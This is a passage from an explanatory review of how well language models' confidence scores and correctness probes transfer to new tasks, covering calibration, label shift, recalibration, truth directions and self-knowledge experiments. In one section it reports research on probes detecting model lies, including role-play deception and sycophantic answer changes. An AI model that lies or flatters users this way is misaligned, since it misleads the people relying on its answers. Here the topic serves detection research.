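The method fails on long answers because it falls back on a score that is no better than random. Even on the same dataset, its PRR was 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, against 0.32 for the probe alone. Ranking the scores also requires a batch of answers, so a live system would need a stock of earlier answers for comparison. The result is a blend of ranks, which would still have to be converted into a probability.

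### Changing the model a little

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, report better transfer when they fine-tuned the model with LoRA instead of keeping it fixed. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. One can switch these matrices off when the model answers and on when it rates the answer, so the answers don't change.

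Their best version is in effect a trained P(True). Training on graded answers adjusts only the LoRA matrices, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions of ordinary text close to the original ones. The penalty improved calibration, lowering the average ECE across six models from 0.299 to 0.108, but barely changed the AUROC, which rose from 0.702 to 0.716.

The six models were versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For training, the researchers drew about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, including ones on science, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics. They tested on MMLU in its usual multiple-choice form and without the options, so the model had to write an answer. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods, and worked nearly as well as training on 20,000.

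The trained models were tested under shifts in subject, question format, and whether a question had an answer. The training data contained almost no social science, yet the confidence scores were about as good there as in other fields. A model trained on multiple-choice questions gave good scores for written answers, and training on written answers worked even better for multiple-choice questions. The trained models also gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions than untrained P(True) did.

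These changes are all real but fairly small. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and so are several of the 16 training datasets. The setup is close to ProbeDrift's training on a mix of other datasets, but with more than ten times as many examples. ProbeDrift's probes did best on unseen short answers when trained on such a mix.

The researchers also tested two of the models on programming, which is much farther from the training questions. The ranking held up surprisingly well, while calibration was erratic:

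| | Share of programs right | AUROC, untrained P(True) | AUROC, trained | ECE, untrained P(True) | ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |

Llama 2 almost never wrote a correct program. With so few successes, the trained model's ECE of 0.464 implies that its average confidence in its programs was up to about 50%. Giving every program a confidence of zero would have produced an ECE of 0.032. Still, the AUROC of 0.800 means that correct programs mostly scored higher than wrong ones.

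Kapoor and colleagues conclude that probing a fixed model is usually not enough. Their probe failed to transfer from multiple-choice questions to written answers, and the LoRA version did better after transfer than the probe did even when trained directly on written answers. This is good evidence for LoRA, but the probe used the last layer, which Stacey and colleagues later found to transfer far worse than the middle ones. The gap could well have been smaller with a middle-layer probe.

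### Probes for models that judge

The experiments with fixed models described so far mainly measured ranking. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes specifically for calibration. They studied judge models, which read two responses to the same prompt, write out some reasoning and choose the better one. Developers use these judges to compare models and provide rewards in training, so it helps to know which verdicts to trust.

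The linear probe reads the hidden state at the last token and predicts whether the verdict is right. It is trained to minimize the Brier score, and a middle layer again worked best. The prompt also includes an instruction to express uncertainty in words before the verdict. The probe can therefore use both that stated uncertainty and information in the hidden state that the judge's output leaves out.

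The training data, PPE, consist of about 23,000 pairs of responses. In some of them one response is correct and the other is wrong, on questions of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. In the others, the label is a person's preference. The two unseen test sets are JudgeBench, with difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and RewardBench, which focuses on chat and also covers safety, coding and reasoning. These are the average ECEs for six judges based on Llama and Qwen models:

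| | PPE, correctness | PPE, preference | JudgeBench (unseen) | RewardBench (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

On JudgeBench, the probe's ECE is twice what it was on PPE's correctness questions, but still the lowest of the three. This is one of the better results for calibration on unseen data, and the probe needs a tenth of the computation that sampling does. But the test is fairly easy, because JudgeBench covers much the same fields as PPE.

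On RewardBench, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe for all six judges. For the 8-billion-parameter version of J1, a judge trained for the task, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007 and the probe had an ECE of 0.190. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier, so the judges are usually right and their habitually high stated confidence matches their accuracy. The probe's scores are too low, which the researchers call conservative and argue is desirable in medicine or law, where a confident mistake is harmful.

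If the probe is too cautious because RewardBench is easier than its training data, then it should be too confident on data harder than PPE. Kadavath and colleagues found their value heads too cautious in some cases and too confident in others. A developer who wants extra caution would do better to raise the cutoff than to rely on the test questions being easy.

The probe's advantage on JudgeBench also lies mostly in calibration rather than ranking. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the probe's ECE was about half that of stated confidence (0.077 against 0.145), but the AUROCs were practically the same (0.581 and 0.580). Across seven judges, the probe's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.71. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence ranked the verdicts slightly better than the probe, and a score computed from the judge's logits did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.715 against the probe's 0.620.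 The probe had mostly learned to lower the judges' confidence to a level closer to their accuracy, which changes when the questions get easier.

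## Why calibration is lost on a new task and what restores it

The probe for judge models was too cautious on RewardBench because the judges were right more often there than on the probe's training data. A changed base rate like this is the simplest explanation for lost calibration, but it does not explain why the ranking sometimes gets worse as well. That may happen because the model's hidden states indicate a right answer differently on the new task, or because the score relies on a cue, such as topic or length, that correlated with success only in the training data.

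### A changed base rate

In the earlier invented example of a calibrated score, the model gets half its answers right. The score is 0.8 for four fifths of the right answers and one fifth of the wrong ones, and 0.2 for the rest.

On another task, the model gets 90 of 100 questions right. As before, 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones score 0.8, and the rest score 0.2. So 72 right and 2 wrong answers score 0.8, while 18 right and 8 wrong answers score 0.2. Answers at 0.8 are now right 97% of the time, and answers at 0.2 are right 69% of the time. A system that withholds every answer below 0.5 would withhold 26 answers, 18 of them right.

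The AUROC is still 0.80 because it does not depend on the share of answers that are right. A change in this base rate therefore damages calibration but not ranking.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. For an answer with score $s$ on a task with base rate $b$, the odds of being right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

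If the score separates right from wrong answers equally well on both tasks, the first fraction on the right-hand side stays the same and only the odds of the base rate change. Write $L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds of a probability. Then

$$L(p_{\text{new}}) = L(p_{\text{old}}) + L(b_{\text{new}}) - L(b_{\text{old}})$$

In the example, the odds of the base rate rise from 1 to 9, so the odds for every score should be nine times as high. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4, which become 36, a probability of 97%.

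The correction can be large, as in the experiment with GPT-3. Lin and colleagues report a median accuracy of 21% on the training questions and 65% on the Multi-answer test. These correspond to odds of 0.27 and 1.86, a ratio of about 7. A stated confidence of 30% has odds of 0.43, which become 3.0 when multiplied by 7, so it should rise to about 75%. Likewise, a stated 10% should rise to 44% and a stated 50% to 87%.

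However, these accuracies are medians across types of question, whereas a base rate is an average over all questions. The results for the constant baseline imply averages of about 26% and 58%. Using those averages, the correction raises a stated 30% to only 62%, so it depends heavily on a good estimate of the base rate.

Statisticians call this situation label shift. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give the example of a program that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms and is then used where the disease is more common. Sick people have the same symptoms as before, but someone with a given symptom is now more likely to be sick. On simulated data, *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) found that correcting for the shift restored nearly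 perfect calibration, even when the researchers had to estimate the shift. The correction does not repair other errors in the score. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, a score that was wrong by some amount in log-odds on the old task will be wrong by the same amount on the new one.

### When the scores have already adjusted

A lower base rate does not always mean that scores should be lowered. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right. Its score is 0.9 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one. On a task with equal numbers of each, the base rate is 60%. On a task with three hard questions for every easy one, it is 45%. The score is calibrated on both tasks because the larger share of hard questions lowers the average score as much as the base rate. Applying the correction anyway would reduce 0.9 to 0.83 and 0.3 to 0.19,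 which are both too low.

*Shift Happens* (2021) uses the term covariate shift for cases where the mix of questions changes but the chance of success on each kind of question does not. Real tasks can fall between this case and label shift. In *Blind Spots*, for example, models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rate fell, so the full correction would have counted part of the change twice.

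Under label shift, a developer can estimate the new base rate without grading any answers. In the example with 100 questions, the share of answers that score 0.8 is $0.2 + 0.6b$, where $b$ is the base rate. If 74% of the answers on a new task score 0.8, the base rate must be 90%. Alexandari and colleagues describe Saerens and colleagues' general version of this method and find it hard to beat as long as the scores were calibrated on the original task.

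The method would be risky for language models because it treats every change in the scores as a change in the base rate. The trivia-trained value head was badly underconfident on Lambada, where it gave uniformly low scores. From those scores, the method would have estimated that the model was usually wrong and lowered them further.

### Refitting with labeled answers

Grading some answers from the new task is safer. The usual correction, Platt scaling, takes the log-odds $\ell$ of the original score and fits a slope $a$ and an offset $d$:

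$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\ell + d)}}$$

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses this formula for language tasks, with $\ell$ computed from the model's logits. The formula reduces to the base-rate correction when the slope $a$ is fixed at 1, and to temperature scaling, with $a = 1/T$, when the offset is fixed at 0.

For a single score like this one, temperature scaling cannot correct for a large change in base rate. It can move a score toward or away from 50% but never across it, so no temperature can turn 30% into 75%. It also can't correct 95% confidence on a task where the model is right 30% of the time, because raising the temperature can lower the confidence only toward 50%. An offset can make both corrections because it can move scores across 50%.

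Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, sets the offset so that the average corrected score equals the share of right answers in the labeled sample, so the developer doesn't need to know how much the scores have already adjusted. If their average already equals that share, the fitted offset is zero. If the scores are too extreme or not extreme enough, the slope needs fitting as well. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) fitted both the offset and the slope for an image classifier, whose probabilities were miscalibrated even without label shift.

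How many labeled answers does this take? The new base rate comes from a sample of $n$ answers, so its log-odds have a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,b(1-b)}}$$

With a base rate of 65% and 20 labeled answers, the standard error is 0.47, so the corrected 75% from the GPT-3 example could easily come out anywhere between 65% and 83%. With 100 answers, the range narrows to between 71% and 79%. Very hard tasks need more labeled answers. If the model gets 5% of questions right, a sample of 20 will contain no right answers about a third of the time, and no finite offset will fit.

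*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested this on Laya, a model that makes several types of decision, such as choices and scores. The researchers grouped the decisions by type and number of options, fitted a correction for each group, and measured the average ECE on held-out data. Temperature scaling reached 0.089 with 10 labeled items per group and only improved to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 items and reached 0.046 with 320. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, needed 80 items to match the improvement temperature scaling made with 10. A few dozen labels per group are therefore enough for a simple correction, but more flexible ones need more.

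Setting a reliable confidence cutoff is harder. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) looked for the cutoff above which at least 90% of a model's answers would be right. They tested many mixtures of MMLU's 57 subjects, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology. For Google's PaLM 2 Large, a cutoff based on 20 labeled answers from the mixture met the target only 47% of the time. A cutoff based on all subjects together met it 64% of the time, even though it ignored which subjects were in the mixture.

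Li and colleagues got the best result, 85%, without any labels from the new mixture. They trained a second language model to predict, from 20 unlabeled questions, how accurate the first model's answers would be above each level of confidence. The second model was trained on labeled results for thousands of other mixtures of the same subjects, so it could identify the subjects in a new mixture and use the first model's earlier results on them. The experiment also shows why an overall correction may not work for a user who asks about one subject. LLaMA 65B had a lower ECE on MMLU as a whole than on most of its subjects, because overconfidence in some subjects canceled underconfidence in others.

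Refitting can greatly improve a model's confidence scores while doing little to show which individual answers are right. Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the confidence that Qwen3-8B stated before answering, using labels from each dataset. On SimpleQA, the Brier score fell from 0.467 to 0.027. They also asked the model whether it could answer, "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The Brier score for that measure fell from 0.601 to 0.028. The two results are almost equal probably because the model nearly always fails on SimpleQA, so both corrections mostly amounted to predicting failure. On TriviaQA, where the model's right and wrong answers were more mixed, the Brier score for stated confidence improved only from 0.246 to 0.166.

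These corrections cannot fix a poor ranking, because they keep the scores in the same order, although isotonic regression can create ties. Comparing AUROC across tasks can also help show why calibration was lost. If only the base rate had changed, the AUROC would have stayed the same. The trivia-trained value head ranked Lambada questions much worse than trivia questions, so something else must have changed too.

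### Signals that differ between tasks

A model might represent a correct fact and a correct calculation differently, so a probe trained on one would miss the other. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that this is the main obstacle. The Apple researchers trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answers were right. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ), SimpleQA, SQuAD (questions about a passage), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) and GSM8K.

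Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test general knowledge, but not to biology or mathematics. For the main Qwen probes, the cosine similarity between directions from different datasets was mostly below 0.5, though it exceeded 0.7 between TriviaQA and NQ.

The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state as possible. These predicted correctness about as well as the ordinary probes, but most pairs of sparse probes had less than 15% of their numbers in common. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30%.

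More varied training did not close the gap. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh, whichever dataset they left out. A more complex design with 16 small neural networks and a mechanism for choosing among them did no better. (Mixed-task training had improved P(IK) on GSM8K, but that involved training the whole model.)

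The most direct test was to find the best weighted sum of the six other probes' directions, using labeled answers from the seventh dataset to choose the weights. Even with those labels, the combined direction did worse than the seventh dataset's own probe, which therefore relied at least partly on information the other six had not found. The datasets may still share a signal that all six probes missed, since many different directions can work equally well on a single dataset.

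The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The small overlap between sparse probes is also weaker evidence than it looks. When several numbers in the hidden state carry the same information, a sparse probe keeps one of them almost arbitrarily, so two probes can read the same signal from different numbers.

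Azizian and colleagues say the difference in directions causes the poor transfer. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.59 between how similar two probes are and how well one works on the other's task. Similarity therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer (0.59² ≈ 0.35). Even that third may not be causal, because differences between tasks in difficulty, answer length or format could produce both different directions and poor transfer.

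If the signals do differ between tasks, the solution is to train a new probe on labeled answers from the new task. This usually works, and Stacey and colleagues found that probes could still predict correctness from the hidden states when fitted to the new data. But fitting a probe takes more labels than fitting an offset, because the probe has to learn a direction rather than a single number.

### Cues that work in one dataset

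A probe can also fail because it learned to recognize the topic of a question rather than whether the model knows the answer. Suppose a model is good at geography and bad at sports. A probe that only recognizes geography questions will have a good AUROC on a trivia set that contains both. On geography questions alone, it will give every question nearly the same score and rank them no better than chance. The text-only predictor that did well on trivia but badly on Olympic medals may have failed this way.

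Question length can mislead a model in the same way if longer questions happen to be harder in the training set. Lin and colleagues considered whether a similar cue, the size of the numbers in a question, could explain how well GPT-3's stated confidence worked, and reported that it could not.

A probe can work on its training task and fail on a new one either because it learned cues specific to its training dataset or because the hidden states encode correctness differently for each task. In the first case, the hidden states may also contain a more general signal, which the probe could learn from better training data. In the second, no choice of training data from the old task will help.

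One way to test this is to choose training questions so that the model is right equally often on every topic and at every length, which breaks the link between those cues and success. If a probe trained on these questions transfers better than the old one, the old one was relying on those cues. If the new probe still works on its own task but transfers no better, task-specific signals become a more likely explanation. Azizian and colleagues did not balance their data this way, so their results fit either explanation.

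The clearest example of a misleading cue comes from research on whether a model represents a given statement as true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" failed on statements with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. For a statement on topic $i$, they approximate the hidden state as

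$$h = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both ordinary and negated statements, while $t_P$ points from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones.

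With ordinary statements alone, the two directions are indistinguishable, and a probe based on the difference of means learns their sum, $t_G + t_P$. For negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along $t_G - t_P$. How well the probe separates them depends on

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

If the two directions are equally strong, this is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If $t_P$ is stronger, the probe ranks the false ones above the true ones.

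*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this pattern across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In early layers, $t_P$ was much stronger than $t_G$, and a probe trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. By the middle layers, $t_G$ was stronger, and the same kind of probe worked on both. This may partly explain why probes on middle layers transfer better than others, although the last layers have a different problem.

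Bürger and colleagues fixed this by training on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements. They also balanced the topics, because they found features that indicated truth only within one topic. After they removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics.

### The dispute over a shared truth direction

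Bürger and colleagues conclude that models have a general truth direction. They used statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the classes of animals. When they trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, it was right about 94% of the time. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations.

The lie detector was also right about 94% of the time on replies from role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent with a reason to hide a termite problem. The prompt in that scenario mentions the termites, so the model has the correct information when it lies. When the model makes an honest mistake, it may represent its wrong answer as true. A detector that works well on lies could therefore miss honest mistakes, which would make it a poor confidence score.

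This difference explains much of the apparent conflict with Azizian and colleagues, who studied the model's own answers. The tasks also differed. Bürger and colleagues used short factual statements, while most of the failures Azizian and colleagues found involved biology or mathematics.

Poulis and colleagues tested supplied statements that took more work to check. A probe trained on one-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, which is strong evidence for a shared direction. But probes transferred poorly when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on the two-city version of this task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five cities. Transfer failed similarly on arithmetic with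 two or three operations. The harder statements were also longer, so Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out length as a cause.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and task-specific directions exist side by side. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well between statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They nearly always failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on every kind of data worked on all of them.

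| | What the probes judged | Where they transferred | Where they failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues | Supplied statements and role-play lies | New topics, "and" and "or", German, role-play lies | Negated statements, if trained only on ordinary ones |
| Poulis and colleagues | Supplied statements | Negation, pairs of facts, one-step sums to facts | Counting, arithmetic with several steps |
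| Ying and colleagues | Supplied statements and several kinds of lie | Definitions, facts, logic, fiction, ethics | Sycophantic lies, and lies told on instruction |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Among general-knowledge datasets | Biology, mathematics |

The joint probe could succeed without a general direction, because a sum of several task-specific directions could also work on every task it was trained on, as long as the directions didn't interfere with one another. Ying and colleagues take the probe's success as evidence that a general direction exists, but Azizian and colleagues got a similar result by adding up their separate probes and took it as evidence that the directions were unrelated. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. They base this on the finding that pushing the model's internal state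 along the specific directions mostly made it favor correct answers more, while pushing it along the general one had the opposite effect.

They also dispute the use of plain cosine similarity, which counts every dimension of the hidden state equally, including those that barely vary. Weighting the dimensions by how they vary in the test data gave a measure that explained 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the plain version. But the weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on the test task and was nearly perfect there. The result therefore means that a probe transfers when it agrees with a probe that already works, which doesn't explain why it transfers.

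Training on far more datasets may help. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 transferred robustly. Azizian and colleagues had only six datasets to train on. A decisive test for confidence scores would use dozens of datasets of the model's own answers, balance obvious cues such as length, and leave whole fields, such as mathematics, out of training.

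Even a shared direction would not guarantee calibrated scores. Bürger and colleagues found that ordinary and negated statements needed slightly different cutoffs along $t_G$, so they had to add a second measurement to account for the difference.

### Conformal prediction as a cautious fallback

If a developer can't get accurate probabilities on a new task, it may be enough to limit how often wrong answers get through. Conformal prediction does this by choosing a cutoff from labeled examples. In the version that Azizian and colleagues used, the developer picks a limit $\alpha$, and the cutoff $\tau$ should satisfy

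$$P(\text{score} > \tau \mid \text{wrong}) \le \alpha$$

Suppose the limit is 30% and the developer has 99 wrong answers from the task. The cutoff is the 30th highest of their scores. If a new wrong answer comes from the same source, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them. It scores above the cutoff only if it ranks in the top 30, which happens 30% of the time.

This argument holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or uninformative. With random scores, the cutoff would still hold back 70% of the wrong answers, but it would also hold back 70% of the right ones. The guarantee is an average over many samples and new answers, so any particular cutoff may let through somewhat more than 30% of the wrong answers.

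The method does require the labeled wrong answers to resemble the new ones, and on an unseen task they may not. Azizian and colleagues tested this by training probes on all but one dataset and applying the cutoffs to the one they had left out, with a limit of 30%:

| | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cutoff | 34% | 69% | 52% |
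| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the limit on average, but in a fifth of cases it let through 47% or more of the wrong answers. The version for several tasks uses a much stricter cutoff to allow for differences between tasks. It stayed below the limit in at least 80% of cases, but it also rejected three quarters of the right answers. This protection depends on the new task differing from the earlier ones no more than they differ from one another.

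Labeled answers from the new task restore the ordinary guarantee, and few are needed. A limit of 30% requires at least 3 wrong answers among them and a limit of 5% requires at least 19, though more would make the cutoff steadier.

The guarantee still holds when only the base rate changes, because it concerns only wrong answers, and their scores stay the same. But the change affects how far a user can trust the accepted answers. Suppose a system accepts 24% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. On a task where the model gets half the questions right, 73% of the accepted answers are right. On a task where it gets a tenth of them right, only 23% are.

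## Whether the score reflects the model's own knowledge

A confidence score can rank a model's answers well without reflecting anything particular to that model. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a predictor that detects them will get a good AUROC for almost any model. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their value heads might be detecting such generally hard questions.

A formula adapted from educational testing separates the two. Let $p_{mi}$ be the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly, and let $L$ again stand for log-odds:

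$$L(p_{mi}) = a_m - d_i + e_{mi}$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's overall ability, $d_i$ is the question's difficulty for models in general, and $e_{mi}$ is whatever those two leave out. For example, a model whose training text included a small town's newspaper may be able to name the mayor when stronger models cannot, which would make $e_{mi}$ large for that model and question.

If a score only estimates difficulty, a second model given the first model's record of right and wrong answers should predict the first model's success as well as the first model can. If the score draws on the first model's own knowledge, that model should predict its own success better than the second model can. Both need the same record because some of $e_{mi}$ is visible from outside. For example, the record might show that the first model is weak on opera, which any predictor trained on it could learn.

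### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own P(IK) on TriviaQA.

The two models got many of the same questions right, so the informative questions are those that only one of them answered correctly. These are the average P(IK) scores that each model gave them:

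| Questions | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave the higher average score to the questions it could answer. If the scores measured only general difficulty, both models would have given the higher average to the same set of questions. The scores therefore contain some information about the particular model, but the differences are only 0.055 and 0.068. Even a perfect P(IK) would not show a difference of 1, since each model probably gets many of these questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. Still, Kadavath and colleagues see plenty of room for improvement.

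This result does not show where the information came from. Each model had trained on its own record, so it could have learned its strong and weak topics from the labels, as an outsider could. In a further experiment, the researchers therefore trained both models on both records:

| | Predicting A, AUROC | Predicting A, Brier score | Predicting B, AUROC | Predicting B, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
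| Starting from A | 0.863 | 0.149 | 0.846 | 0.158 |
| Starting from B | 0.863 | 0.150 | 0.872 | 0.144 |

Model B was better than model A at predicting which questions B would answer correctly, but A was no better than B at predicting which ones A would. The results were similar when only the questions where the two models differed were included. Kadavath and colleagues call these results mixed but encouraging.

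The tie on A's record doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because B may simply be the better predictor, which would cancel out any advantage A had at predicting itself. One can remove such overall differences by comparing the average AUROC for self-prediction with the average for predicting the other model:

$$S = \frac{(\mathrm{AUROC}_{A \to A} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{B \to B}) - (\mathrm{AUROC}_{A \to B} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{B \to A})}{2}$$

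The arrow points from the predictor to the model whose success it predicts. Each model appears once as a predictor and once as a target on each side of the subtraction, so a generally better predictor or an easier target doesn't affect $S$. For A and B, $S$ is 0.013, a small advantage for self-prediction.

### Larger models predicting each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the crossed training with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The models wrote full answers to MMLU questions, and another model graded them against the correct answers. The researchers then trained both models with LoRA on about 10,000 graded examples from each model. The predictor saw only the question in one version, as with P(IK), and both the question and the answer in the other, as with P(True).

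| Model whose success is predicted | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was clearly better than Llama at predicting whether each model's answer was correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%. A predictor that can answer a question correctly can check the other model's answer against its own. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness, and that a predictor's strength matters more than whether it is judging its own answers.

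The main evidence given for the version without the answer is accuracy. Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's success correctly 78.2% of the time. But always predicting that Llama would succeed would also have been right about 78% of the time, so this comparison could hardly have detected self-knowledge. The AUROCs for this version are more informative, and they resemble the earlier result. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen, and the two were about equal at predicting Llama.

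Xiao and colleagues also tested smaller pairs of models. Applying the formula for $S$ to their AUROCs gives:

| Pair | $S$, question only | $S$, question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | 0.013 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | 0.009 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | |

Before the answer, all three pairs show a small self-advantage, as A and B did. Each advantage is too small to be convincing on its own. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC at predicting itself from the question was 0.719 in one experiment and 0.730 in another, a difference as large as most of the advantages.

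Once a model sees the answer, it loses its advantage in predicting its own correctness and does worse on its own answers than on other models'. This is probably because it tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible, which also made P(True) less reliable on a model's own answers. In a test of five small models without any training, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model's correctness, but it was worse at predicting its own (an AUROC of 0.794) than any of the others' (0.819 to 0.844).

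The strongest evidence for shared difficulty comes from the "generalized" model in the paper's title, a Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. Part of this lead may come from longer training, because the generalized model was trained on eight times as many examples. For Llama3.1-8B, the lead shrank from 0.033 to 0.018 when both versions trained until more training stopped helping. Other models' records helped even when the predictor wasn't shown the answer, raising the AUROC for Llama3.1-8B from 0.735 to 0.781. The generalized model also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, whose record it wasn't trained on, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a version trained on that record. Kapoor and colleagues had also found that a model trained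 to estimate uncertainty could do so for other models' answers.

The generalized model's prompt names the model whose answer it is evaluating. In a version given only the chosen option, removing the name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of the generalized model's performance did not depend on being told which model had answered.

### Questions on which the models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. The models they compared were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Even if one model's hidden states showed only whether that model would answer correctly, predictions based on them would also be right about another model for about 80% of factual questions.

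Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the target's own hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer, and others used another model's. The researchers tested the probes on all questions, and then only on those where one of the two models was right and the other wrong. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and a follow-up added Qwen3-32B.

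The table gives the AUROC of the target model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, at the best layer. The averages cover all four target models.

| | All questions, average | Disagreements, average | Disagreements, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.005 to 0.065 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.005 | 0.041 | 0.012 to 0.081 |
| HotpotQA (facts, without the paragraphs) | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.031 to 0.045 |
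| MATH (competition problems) | −0.007 | 0.003 | −0.007 to 0.011 |
| GSM1K (school mathematics) | −0.021 | −0.079 | −0.145 to 0.015 |

On facts, the self-advantage is close to zero across all questions and about 0.04 on questions where the models disagree. It falls to about 0.02 when averaged over layers instead of taken at the best layer. On MATH, neither kind of probe has an advantage. On GSM1K, the outside probes did much better than the self-probes for the three smaller models, but each pair of those models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions, so these figures are very uncertain.

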